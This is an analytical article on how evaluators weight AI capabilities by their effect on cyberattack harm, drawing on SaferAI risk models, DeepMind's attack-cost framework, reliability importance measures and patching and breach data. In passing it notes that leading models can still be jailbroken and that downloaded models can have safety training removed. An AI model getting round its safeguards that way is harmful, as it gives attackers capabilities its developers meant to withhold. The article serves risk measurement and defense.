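# Keeping capability risk weights current as defenses and safeguards change

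## Capability risk weights and the harm pathways behind them

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups test AI models on tasks that could help an attacker, such as finding flaws in software or planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. To combine the results into one measure of danger, an evaluator gives each kind of task a capability risk weight, a number that sets how much that kind of task counts. An evaluator who averages the scores is also choosing weights, because averaging counts every task equally.

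Suppose two AI models both average 50 percent on a test. Half the tasks involve exploiting an old software flaw, and half involve writing convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files). The first model solves 80 percent of the flaw tasks and 20 percent of the phishing tasks, and the second does the reverse. If nearly every company has patched the flaw, the second model is more dangerous, even though the averages are the same. Giving the flaw a weight of 0.1 and phishing a weight of 0.9 produces danger scores of 26 percent for the first model and 74 percent for the second. Those weights might have been badly wrong before the patch came out.

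The problem also occurs in practice. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 benchmarks, warns that systems that look equivalent in a standard comparison can pose substantially different risks once people use them. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinctions.

### The basic terms

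A capability is something an AI system can do, which evaluators measure with a defined set of tasks. It does harm only when someone uses it to complete a sequence of steps, called a harm pathway. In a ransomware attack, for instance, the criminals must get into a network, spread through it, lock the files and collect a payment. A harm pathway is live if some actor could complete it with non-negligible probability against the defenses now in place. If defenders fix an old software flaw that let the criminals into the network, the pathway through that flaw is no longer live, but one through phishing may still be.

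A risk weight should therefore come from a capability's effect on expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its severity. Dividing each weight by their total gives relative weights that add up to one. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treating capability scores as inputs to a risk model and likelihood and harm as its output.

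Baseline risk is the expected harm from a pathway when attackers use little or no AI. Uplift is how much using AI increases their chance of success, speed or scale. A pathway with a large baseline risk and no uplift is a serious problem for society, but it is not a reason to give an AI capability a high weight.

A defense is anything outside the AI system that makes a step harder for an attacker, such as a software patch or the screening of DNA orders. A model safeguard is a measure by the AI developer that limits misuse, such as refusals, filters, account monitoring or restricted access. When either changes, the correct value of a weight can change too, which is called drift. For example, a weight might need to fall because companies start to patch faster. If the weight was instead wrong when published because experts misjudged the pathway, that is an error rather than drift, and more frequent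 updating would not have helped.

### SaferAI's six-step method

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has published the fullest method for getting from benchmark scores to expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it in six steps. The method produces an estimate of harm rather than a list of weights, but it provides the figure needed to set a weight, which is the change in expected harm when attackers gain a capability.

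The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). SaferAI's cybersecurity categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail. The analysts keep combinations that have been common, drop implausible ones (hobbyists do not usually attack well-guarded defense targets) and include cases where they expect AI to make a difference.

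They then break each scenario into four risk factors: the number of actors, the number of attempts each actor makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplied together, these give the expected annual harm. The success probability is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete every step:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of completing a step, given that the earlier steps worked. If an attacker can try two independent ways of completing the same step, which succeed with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one works is a + b − ab.

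In a hypothetical example, 300 criminal groups each attempt an attack four times a year. The attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, so 5 percent of the 1,200 attempts are expected to succeed. If each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected harm is $12 million a year.

In the third step, the analysts estimate baseline values of these quantities for a world without AI. They use historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. To test whether this review was more than a formality, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one person.

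The next step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that serve as indirect evidence about the risk factors. SaferAI uses benchmarks. A controlled study of people working with and without AI would measure uplift more directly, but it is expensive and its result applies to one AI model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies of this kind can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week. A benchmark is cheap to run again. It must still separate strong AI models from weak ones, researchers must trust it, and its tasks must resemble the steps in the scenario. SaferAI also wants tasks that it can rank by difficulty, because the fifth step depends on the ranking.

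That fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists. The experts look at a benchmark task and consider an AI model that solves it more than nine times out of ten but mostly fails at anything harder. They then estimate what the value of the risk factor would be if the attackers had full use of that model. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between those two. The group discusses the answers, and everyone estimates again. In the invented example, the experts might conclude that AI at a certain level raises the third probability from 0.25 to 0.5. Expected harm would double to $24 million, and AI would account for half of it.

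In the last step, the analysts combine the estimates by arranging the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which, and drawing random values from the ranges the experts gave. Each draw uses a single expert's answers, so that one person's optimism or pessimism carries through the whole calculation. After many draws, the analysts can state, for example, the probability that damage in the coming year will exceed a given sum.

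Other researchers have taken up the method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts it among the foundations of the field, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same structure to look for limits on misuse risk that several AI companies could share. The second paper found the evidence in biology too thin to support a numerical limit. The detailed results so far concern cyberattacks.

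### What the method found for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine scenarios. They range from amateurs sending phishing emails to state agencies conducting espionage, and include data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload a service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure facilities. The steps in each model come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' behavior into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to the next. Each model includes only the tactics where failure would make the whole attack fail.

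Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks of 40 tasks each as indicators. Cybench consists of security puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them. Neither tests social engineering (manipulating people), which phishing depends on. They acknowledge this gap and assume that the benchmarks still give some indication.

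SaferAI approached 43 human experts, and nine of them worked through one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the analysts simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles and asking for estimates under each. One human specialist looked over the answers for implausible values.

The risk models showed uplift in seven of the nine scenarios at the level of the best AI in October 2025, when leading systems solved about 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. Uplift was largest for amateur phishing. Estimates of total risk were significantly higher still at a hypothetical level where AI solves every task in both benchmarks. No single risk factor drove the increase in every scenario, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. A capability can matter a great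 deal in one pathway and hardly at all in another, so its weight cannot be set from benchmark scores alone.

In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated harm fell below the baseline. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone lowers the average where the baseline included a long tail of high values. Because part of the fall is an artifact of these ranges, the fall would be a poor reason to set a weight to zero.

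In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower, and the resulting increase in total risk was in places less than a tenth of what the human experts expected. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider them more suitable for comparing and ranking risks. But if the human experts are closer to the truth, even a ranking will underweight pathways where AI mainly brings in more attackers or raises the damage, compared with pathways where it mainly improves the odds of success.

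### Where time enters

Murray and colleagues call their risk models "static, forward-looking mappings" from AI capabilities to risk. They are forward-looking because experts estimated the risk at capability levels that no AI had yet reached. When a better AI model appears, an analyst runs the benchmarks and reads the new risk off the existing curve. The curve itself does not change, so an evaluator who relies on it can track AI progress for some time but will miss any change in how well the world defends itself.

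The numbers partly reflect defenses. Past success rates depend on the security that companies had at the time, and experts are instructed to consider which defenses AI would help attackers overcome and which would hold regardless. But the curve is a slightly old snapshot, because much of the baseline data covers the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. The risk models leave out what happens after that snapshot.

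The estimates leave out new or better defenses, including some that use AI, that defenders might adopt in response to AI-assisted attacks. The reason given is that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This justifies the omission only until defenders catch up. The methodology looks about twelve months ahead, which limits the error as long as nobody uses the estimates after that.

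The calculation also leaves out model safeguards, assuming that every attacker can fully use the AI system's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues defend this by pointing out that even the leading AI models could still be jailbroken (prompted in ways that get around their restrictions), so determined attackers could reach most capabilities anyway. They suggest adding a multiplier, the access factor, for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use, and expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

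Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, but increasingly it only steals them. For such a group, skill at encrypting a network has lost much of its value, whatever the benchmark score. Ransom payments and recovery costs also vary widely from year to year. The authors conclude that risk models will need constant updating and that some will need replacing.

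Leaving out better defenses and safeguards mostly makes the estimate of total risk too high. It also distorts the relative weights, unless the omitted measures would reduce the risk from every pathway by the same proportion, which they rarely do. For example, a patch closes one way into a computer but doesn't stop phishing, and screening DNA orders has no effect on either kind of attack.

Hardly anyone disputes the need for updates. Touzet and colleagues write that risk modeling cannot be done just once. They observe that attackers constantly adapt to new defenses, so models built on past data soon become obsolete. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for regular updates that account for the balance between attackers and defenders.

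There is more disagreement about whether a chain of multiplied factors is the right thing to update. When SaferAI presented its work in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the work left out effects large enough to change the answer. He said that attacks multiply when they turn out to be profitable, defenders spend more when losses mount, and the easiest targets run out. He thought it would be better to show experts the AI model and ask them directly to estimate the annual damage, since they would take such effects into account. SaferAI conceded that the biggest drawback of its risk models for now is probably that they are static. But it doubted that asking experts directly would work better, because each might have a different scenario in mind. It also pointed out that a total alone does not show where the risk comes from.

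The commenter has a strong case if the aim is to forecast total damage. But setting weights means dividing that total among capabilities, which requires some account of the harm pathways. SaferAI would like to use both approaches and calibrate the detailed estimates against the direct ones, but it had not yet had the time or money.

### Measuring cost instead of probability

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examine the resources an attacker needs. They analyzed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records, and selected seven representative types of attack. Within an attack, they look for bottlenecks, which they define as phases that take at least 10 percent of the total resources. A capability matters to the extent that it reduces the resources needed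 to get through a bottleneck.

To locate the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and money a colleague of median skill would need to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. Weaponization, which means building the malicious software or exploit, was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took about 36 percent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, which means gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19 percent.

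Attacker cost can reflect a benefit of defense that success probability may miss. A patient attacker who meets a better-protected network may still get in, but only after months of extra work, which leaves less time for other victims. To estimate expected harm from cost, though, an analyst must still estimate how many more attacks will follow when attacker costs fall. Murray and colleagues prefer probability because it applies more easily to other kinds of risk and does not require converting time, money and knowledge into a single unit. They include costs in their estimate of the number of attempts and regard the two approaches as complementary.

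Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods that they revise as people's purchases change. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind propose a similar "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks that they intend to keep revising along with the bottlenecks and the tests of AI. Their benchmark also gives individual attack techniques relative weights based on how common they are in real incidents. When a defense makes a technique useless, attackers should abandon it, and its weight should fall without anyone having to model the defense. However, the weight falls only after the change appears in the incident data, and it reflects how often attackers use a technique, regardless of how much damage the technique does.

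## Putting defenses into the calculation of a weight

An analyst who knows about a defense can include it directly in the calculation of a weight instead of waiting for incident data to reflect it. A defense can leave the weight of the capability it targets unchanged while lowering the weight of a different capability and raising the weights of several others. Whether this happens depends partly on how the analyst defines a weight.

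### Expected harm with defenses in the formula

For a single harm pathway, the expected harm in a year is the product of SaferAI's four risk factors:

E[H] = N × k × P × D

where N is the number of actors, k the yearly attempts per actor, P the probability of success and D the damage per success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* merges the first two into one annual volume of attacks and adds up the results for all the pathways.

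Defenses mostly act on P. The attacker's chance of completing a step depends on how capable the attacker is at that step (c) and on the defense there (d):

P = p₁(c₁, d₁) × p₂(c₂, d₂) × … × pₙ(cₙ, dₙ)

AI raises c and a patch raises d. Some defenses belong elsewhere in the formula: good backups reduce D, and arrests reduce N.

Model safeguards enter the calculation as a multiplier on the harm that AI adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets this multiplier at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. The multiplier is lower for restricted access and can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download, because people can copy it and remove its safety training. SaferAI's access factor is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

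A weight should count each defense only once. MITRE's catalog of attacker behavior lists evading defenses as a separate tactic, but good evasion also improves an attacker's chances at other steps. Murray and colleagues leave the tactic out or set its probability at 100 percent when their estimates for those other steps already reflect evasion.

A new defense can also make AI's help matter at a step where analysts had good reason to ignore it. To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues do not ask how much AI helps with steps that attackers complete at least 85 percent of the time without it, since there is little left to gain. If a defense cuts the success rate of such a step from 90 percent to 30, AI could help much more, but nobody has estimated how much. The analyst then has to go back to the experts for an estimate, rather than just change one number in the risk model.

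### Three definitions of a weight

Reliability engineers have long measured which component of a machine matters most. Their measures also apply to an attack if we treat each step as a component and the attack's success as the machine working.

The simplest measure is the marginal effect of a step, which engineers call Birnbaum importance. Rausand's university lecture slides, *Component Importance*, define it as the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to one component's reliability. For an attack, this is ∂P/∂pᵢ, the change in the overall probability of success per unit change in one step's probability, with the other steps held fixed. It also equals P when the step is certain to work minus P when it is certain to fail, because P is linear in each step's probability. For the same reason, the marginal weight holds even for large changes, provided that only one step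 changes.

In a chain of steps, the marginal weight of one step is the product of the probabilities of all the others, so the hardest step has the largest weight. When attackers need only one of several alternatives to work, the easiest alternative has the largest weight. In both cases, the formula leaves out the probability of the step or alternative being weighted. *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) reports this as one of the main criticisms of the measure.

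Elasticity brings that probability back in by multiplying the marginal weight by pᵢ/P. It gives the percentage change in the overall probability of success when a step's probability rises by 1 percent of its current value. Engineers call it criticality importance. In a single chain, every step has an elasticity of 1, however strong or weak the defenses are, so weighting the steps by elasticity produces a plain average. Elasticities differ only when attackers have more than one route.

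Murray and colleagues use a third definition to divide the increase in harm among its causes. It relies on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. The analyst starts with the harm without AI, switches the factors one at a time to their values with AI, and notes how much each switch adds. The order of switching can affect the answer, so the analyst averages over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply this to the logarithm of the harm, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. When the harm is a pure product, order stops mattering, and each factor's contribution is the logarithm of its multiplicative gain:

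φᵢ = log(value with AI ÷ value without AI)

Suppose AI doubles the probability of success and brings in 50 percent more attackers, so that harm triples. The success probability's share of the increase is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63 percent, and the number of attackers has the other 37 percent. If AI makes some factor worse for the attacker, that factor's share is negative, and Murray and colleagues scale the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100 percent.

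In their results, the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would draw police attention and that criminals lacked the infrastructure to make them. With AI at the level of the best systems at the time, gaining initial access was among the largest contributors to success in many scenarios, but its share was negative in some others.

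Using the logarithm can hide the effect of a defense. In a pure product, a defense that halves a step's success rate both with and without AI leaves that step's gain unchanged, so all the shares stay the same even though the harm that AI adds has halved.

### An example with two routes

Suppose attackers can reach a company's files by two independent routes and try both in every attempt. On route A, they exploit a flaw in the company's software (step A1) and then take control of the server behind it (A2). On route B, they trick an employee into revealing a password (B1) and then turn that employee's account into an administrator's (B2). Each step needs its own capability. The probabilities of success are 0.5 for A1, 0.4 for A2, 0.5 for B1 and 0.2 for B2.

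Route A therefore works 20 percent of the time and route B 10 percent. The probability that at least one works is 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.28. If A1 were certain to work, this probability would be 0.46. If A1 were certain to fail, only route B could work, and the probability would be 0.10. The marginal weight of A1 is the difference, 0.36.

If a defense cuts A1 from 0.5 to 0.05, the overall success rate falls to 0.118. With 200 criminal groups each making five attempts a year and $100,000 of damage from each success, expected harm falls from $28 million a year to $11.8 million.

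The Shapley shares also require values without AI. We assume that each step is half as likely to succeed without AI, and that the defense cuts A1's chance of success to a tenth with or without AI. Because two alternative routes do not form a pure product, the simple logarithm no longer applies, and the shares below are averages over all 24 orders of the steps.

| Step | Probability, before → after | Marginal weight | Elasticity | Shapley share (logarithms) |
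|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (defended) | 0.5 → 0.05 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.64 → 0.15 | 33% → 9% |
| A2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.45 → 0.045 | 0.64 → 0.15 | 33% → 9% |
| B1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.16 → 0.196 | 0.29 → 0.83 | 17% → 41% |
| B2 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.29 → 0.83 | 17% → 41% |

The marginal weight on the capability that overcomes the defended step is unchanged, because it depends only on A2 and route B, and the defense changed neither. The weight on A2 has fallen tenfold, because attackers who can rarely reach the server gain little from being skilled at taking it over.

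Both weights on route B have risen by 22.5 percent, because route B adds nothing in attempts where route A also succeeds, and there are now fewer of those. The size of the rise depends on how high the probabilities are. If route A had initially worked only 0.2 percent of the time, the same tenfold cut would have raised the weights on route B by less than 0.2 percent. The elasticities for route B could still have risen steeply, because elasticity depends on how the remaining risk divides between the routes.

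The four marginal weights add up to 1.37 before the defense and 1.091 after it, so converting them to relative weights raises A1 from 26 percent to 33 percent. An evaluator who publishes only relative weights would report that exploiting the flaw counts for more after a defense has made it ten times harder, and the report would not show that total harm had fallen by more than half.

The defense also has to go into the baseline. In the example, overall success without AI was about 0.074 before the defense and is about 0.030 with it. AI therefore added $20.6 million a year before the defense and adds $8.8 million now. An analyst who updates the figures with AI but subtracts the old baseline gets $4.4 million, half the right answer. This mistake is easy to make when the baseline comes from several years of past incidents.

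### Choosing a definition

The defense lowers the weight of the capability to exploit the flaw by about three quarters when the weight is measured by elasticity, but not when it is measured by marginal effect. Borgonovo explains that ranking by marginal effect amounts to assuming that every probability changes by the same absolute amount, while ranking by elasticity amounts to assuming that every probability changes by the same proportion. In the example, A1 is at 5 percent and B1 is at 50 percent. Using marginal effect therefore assumes that better AI adds as many percentage points to A1 as to B1, while using elasticity assumes that it adds ten times as many to B1.

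Which assumption is more accurate depends on how the defense works. Suppose nine companies in ten have installed a patch that removes the flaw, so skill at exploiting it helps only against the tenth. If better AI raises the attackers' success rate against unpatched companies from 50 to 60 percent, A1 rises only from 0.05 to 0.06. Before the patch, the same improvement would have raised A1 from 0.5 to 0.6. The capability now adds a tenth as much to overall success, so its weight should fall to a tenth of its earlier value.

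Suppose instead that the flaw is still there but new protections make it much harder to exploit, though a sufficiently skilled attacker can get around them. Better AI might then add as many percentage points to A1 as it would have before, in which case the weight should stay at 0.36. An AI model that mastered the step completely would help attackers more than it would have before the defense, raising overall success by 0.342 (from 0.118 to 0.46) instead of 0.18. Rausand calls this gain the improvement potential. He also describes a more realistic version, in which the component reaches the best level currently achievable instead of perfection. That version suits an evaluator who wants to know what the next AI model might do.

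So the marginal weight of a step is only half of the weight of a capability. The other half is how much the capability changes the step:

weight of capability i = N × k × D × (∂P/∂pᵢ) × (∂pᵢ/∂cᵢ)

This covers only the effect on success, so an analyst has to add any effect on the number of attempts or the damage separately. Rausand uses the same multiplication to find how a system responds to a component's failure rate. Borgonovo describes a closely related quantity, the differential importance measure, which multiplies each input's expected change by its marginal effect and divides the product by the sum of these products over all inputs. The results add up to one, so they can be used as relative weights. A marginal effect per extra attempt cannot be compared with a marginal effect per point of probability, but multiplying each by its expected change turns both into amounts of harm, which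 can be compared.

Although it requires more expert elicitation, this seems the best available option for setting a risk weight, because the analyst has to state how much AI is likely to improve each step against the current defense. Other people can then dispute that estimate. With plain marginal effects or elasticities, an equally important assumption is built into the definition, where few readers will notice it.

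Elasticity is still useful for finding where the risk lies today, and in the example it correctly identifies route B. But it can mislead anyone who follows it over time. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, by Laitonen and Niemelä, shows this with a case from nuclear safety, a water line with one pump, one valve and a pipe. Adding a second pump and valve cuts the chance that the system fails from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 47,000. The pipe is unchanged and its marginal importance stays at 1, but its share of the total risk, which in this kind of model equals its elasticity, rises from 0.1 percent to 47 percent. Making the pipe ten times more reliable then moves the original valve most of the way from the low-risk category to the high-risk one, although the valve itself has not changed.

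Laitonen and Niemelä recommend looking at a component's failure probability and its marginal importance together. Each changes only when something relevant to that component has changed. For A1, this would mean publishing its probability of 0.05 next to its marginal weight of 0.36. A reader could then see that the step is well defended and that a breakthrough there would be serious, two facts that an elasticity of 0.15 doesn't separate.

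The Shapley share explains an increase that AI has already caused, or would cause at some specified level. It is a poor guide to what the next improvement would add, but it reflects whether a defense works equally well against attackers with and without AI. The defense in the table does, and the share of A1 falls from 33 percent to 9 percent. If the defense stopped only attackers without AI, leaving A1 at 0.5 for attackers with AI, the share would instead rise to 53 percent.

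### What the example assumes

This example treats the two routes as independent, but real routes seldom are. Suppose A1 and B1 were the same step, such as logging in to the same remote-access system. Overall success before the defense would be 0.26 instead of 0.28, which hardly matters. After the defense it would be 0.026, but an analyst who had recorded the defense only on route A would still report 0.118. Murray and colleagues deal with this by calculating shared steps directly instead of combining finished routes.

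Routes can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. For example, a skilled attacker may do well on both. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the attacker's skill to the diagram as a common cause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same step probabilities for attackers of every level and does not account for correlation between stages. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's measure, defined as a derivative, cannot be used when components depend on one another.

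Each step in the example needs one capability, and no capability serves two steps. In practice, skill at writing code might help with both A1 and B2. If an improvement in coding skill raised both probabilities by the same small amount, its marginal weight would be the sum of the two steps' marginal weights. That sum is 0.76 before the defense and 0.85 after it, so the defense would make coding skill more important. A step that needs several capabilities is harder to handle. Murray and colleagues tie each risk factor to a single benchmark because each added benchmark would multiply the number of estimates they need from experts.

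Weights also give the wrong total when AI improves at several steps of a route at once. Suppose that, after the defense, an AI model restores A1 to 0.5 and raises A2 from 0.4 to 0.8. Multiplying each improvement by its marginal weight and adding the results gives a rise of 0.18 in overall success. The true rise is 0.342, because the low weight on A2 is correct only as long as attackers seldom get past A1. For a model that strong, the analyst should redo the whole calculation instead of using the weights.

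In the example, each step either works or fails. Real attackers can also partly fail, for instance by getting into a network but leaving traces that identify them. Murray and colleagues point out that such partial failures can make later steps harder or change the cost of recovery. A defense that exposes intruders without keeping them out would not change A1, so the analyst can account for its benefit only by lowering the probability of a later step or the damage.

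Finally, the example assumes that attackers keep trying both routes five times a year, however poor their chances become. Murray and colleagues make a similar simplification by not linking the number of actors to the probability of success, though they would expect more actors to try when success is more likely. If many of the criminals in the example gave up, harm would fall well below $11.8 million. If AI made attempts so cheap that each group could make twelve a year instead of five, harm would rise back above $28 million even with the defense in place.

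## Estimating the effect of software patching and network detection

In the two-route example, a defense cut the attackers' chance of success at one step from 50 percent to 5 percent. A real patch takes time to have that effect because it protects only the computers on which someone has installed it. To include a patch in a risk model, an analyst has to estimate the share of targets still exposed and how quickly that share falls. Security companies publish a lot of data on this, but their figures measure different things, and an analyst can easily put the wrong one into the formula.

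### The life of a software flaw

A flaw can sit in a program for years before anyone finds it. A researcher who finds one normally tells the software's maker privately, and the maker writes a patch. Disclosure, when the flaw becomes public, usually comes on the day the maker releases the patch. Users then have to install it, which can take months. If an attacker finds the flaw first, there is no patch to install. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

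Before a software flaw is disclosed, an attacker must be able to find it. Afterward, the description and the patch show where the flaw is, so success depends on how fast the attacker can write a working exploit and reach unpatched computers. Once inside, the attacker has to move through the network undetected. Patches do little to prevent this, so companies rely on software that monitors computers for suspicious behavior and on people who respond to its alerts.

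To weight these capabilities separately, an evaluator needs a separate score for each. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes close to providing them for one of OpenAI's models. In tests of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter tasks in attacking networks, exploiting flaws and evading detection at least once. These scores measure the attacker's side of each step, so the evaluator needs other data on the state of the defense.

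### The share of targets still exposed

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports how quickly organizations fix these flaws, using more than a billion records from Qualys, a company that sells tools for managing them. The records count each place a flaw occurs as a separate instance. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalog, 35 percent of its instances were still open in 2025, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent had no prospect of closing soon.

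Suppose an attacker arrives four weeks after the listing, with an exploit that works half the time on an unpatched computer. The attacker's chance of getting into a given computer was 13.5 percent in 2024 and 17.5 percent in 2025. An AI model that made the exploit work every time would double both figures, adding 13.5 percentage points in 2024 and 17.5 in 2025. For this attacker, the weight on exploiting known flaws should therefore have risen by about 30 percent, even if AI had not improved.

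These figures measure time from the date CISA lists a flaw, which may differ from the date the patch comes out. In 2025, organizations had patched 12.1 percent of instances by the time of the listing, down from 16.6 percent a year earlier. They still took a median of nine days to close a flaw after detecting it, but the number of instances grew by 78 percent in a year, to 527 million. Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools cannot close the gap and that companies need automated repair. Qualys promotes that approach, so the conclusion deserves more caution than the measurements.

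Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report uses the same records, but its headline figures look much worse. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the 13,000 organizations in the 2026 edition had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. In the Qualys data, by contrast, 65 percent of instances were closed within four weeks.

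The likely explanation is that Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organization has dealt with it everywhere. If a company had patched 990 of its 1,000 computers, the flaw would still count as unfixed. Since organizations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, the 43-day median presumably describes only the cases they finished. An analyst who used that median as the time a typical target stays exposed would overstate how well patching protects targets.

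Which count to use depends on whether the attacker needs a particular server or can use any of them. Suppose a company has five servers with the same flaw, and each has a 35 percent chance of being open after four weeks. If those chances were independent, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one server was open. But one team often patches all five together, so the real chance is somewhere between 35 and 88 percent. An attacker who can use any server has that higher chance of finding one open, while an attacker who needs a particular server has a 35 percent chance.

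The risk of leaving a computer unpatched also changes over time. The blogger jcmunera reports that Verizon's researchers found the likelihood of attackers exploiting a flaw again drops by roughly half at 30 days. A computer left unpatched for a year is therefore less than twelve times as likely to suffer an attack as one left unpatched for a month.

### What a negative time to exploitation means

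Google's threat researchers, who work with its incident-response firm Mandiant, also measure how long after a patch's release attackers first exploit a flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative average means that, on average, attackers first exploited flaws before the patch came out. When that happens, every user of the software is exposed until the patch is released, no matter how quickly they usually install patches.

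In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its annual report, Kutscher (2026) infers that exploitation now routinely comes before the patch. This clearly happens often, but the average time from patch to exploitation cannot show how often. For example, if attackers exploited four flaws 40 days before the patch and six flaws 15 days after it, the average would be −7 days, even though prompt patching would have helped against six of the ten.

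The average also doesn't show why it fell. Attackers may be using more zero-days, which would raise the weight on finding unknown flaws. They may also be exploiting flaws sooner after a patch, which would raise the weight on exploiting known ones. An analyst would learn more from the share of exploited flaws that attackers used before the patch and, for the rest, the median delay between patch and exploitation.

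The average also leaves out what happens after the first attack. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most in 2025 were all zero-days, yet patches still mattered for at least two of them. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch came out in late July, and three more did so afterward. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups also exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver software after its April patch. The original attackers had to be able to find or buy an unknown flaw, while the later groups only had to exploit a known one before their targets installed the patch.

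### How attackers get in

Mandiant and Verizon both report how intrusions begin. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes 32 percent of the firm's 2025 investigations with an identified entry route to exploits. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones an employee or a help desk, accounted for 11 percent, and access that a different group had already gained accounted for 10 percent. Email phishing fell to 6 percent from 14 percent the year before.

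Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that exploits started 31 percent of breaches in Verizon's data, up from 20 percent in the previous edition. Exploits overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report. Verizon also found that phishing by voice and text message tends to work better than phishing by email.

Mandiant and Verizon report nearly identical figures for exploits, but the trends differ. Exploits have led Mandiant's list for six years in a row, whereas in Verizon's data they gained 11 percentage points in a single year. An analyst would see strong evidence of drift in Verizon's report alone but might see hardly any in Mandiant's alone.

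This is partly because the samples differ. Mandiant counts the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025, while Verizon combines cases from police forces, response firms and national computer emergency teams between November 2024 and October 2025. The categories also differ. Mandiant lists access from an earlier intrusion as a separate route, which accounts for 30 percent of ransomware cases. Another analyst might trace those cases back to the phishing email or stolen password that let the first group in.

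These shares don't measure how often an attempt succeeds. To calculate that, an analyst would also need the number of attempts. Email phishing may have become a smaller share because filters stop more of it, because criminals send less of it, or because other kinds of attack have grown. Kutscher credits better automated controls and says that attackers have moved to the telephone, which is plausible. The shares are still useful for checking a finished risk model. For example, a model that attributed half of all intrusions to email phishing would be hard to reconcile with Mandiant's data.

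AI does not seem to explain much of the change up to 2025. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers mainly blame organizations' growing inability to keep up with patching. Their data end before the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the number of flaws from CISA's catalog that organizations had to patch rose by nearly 50 percent in 2025. Mandiant also does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

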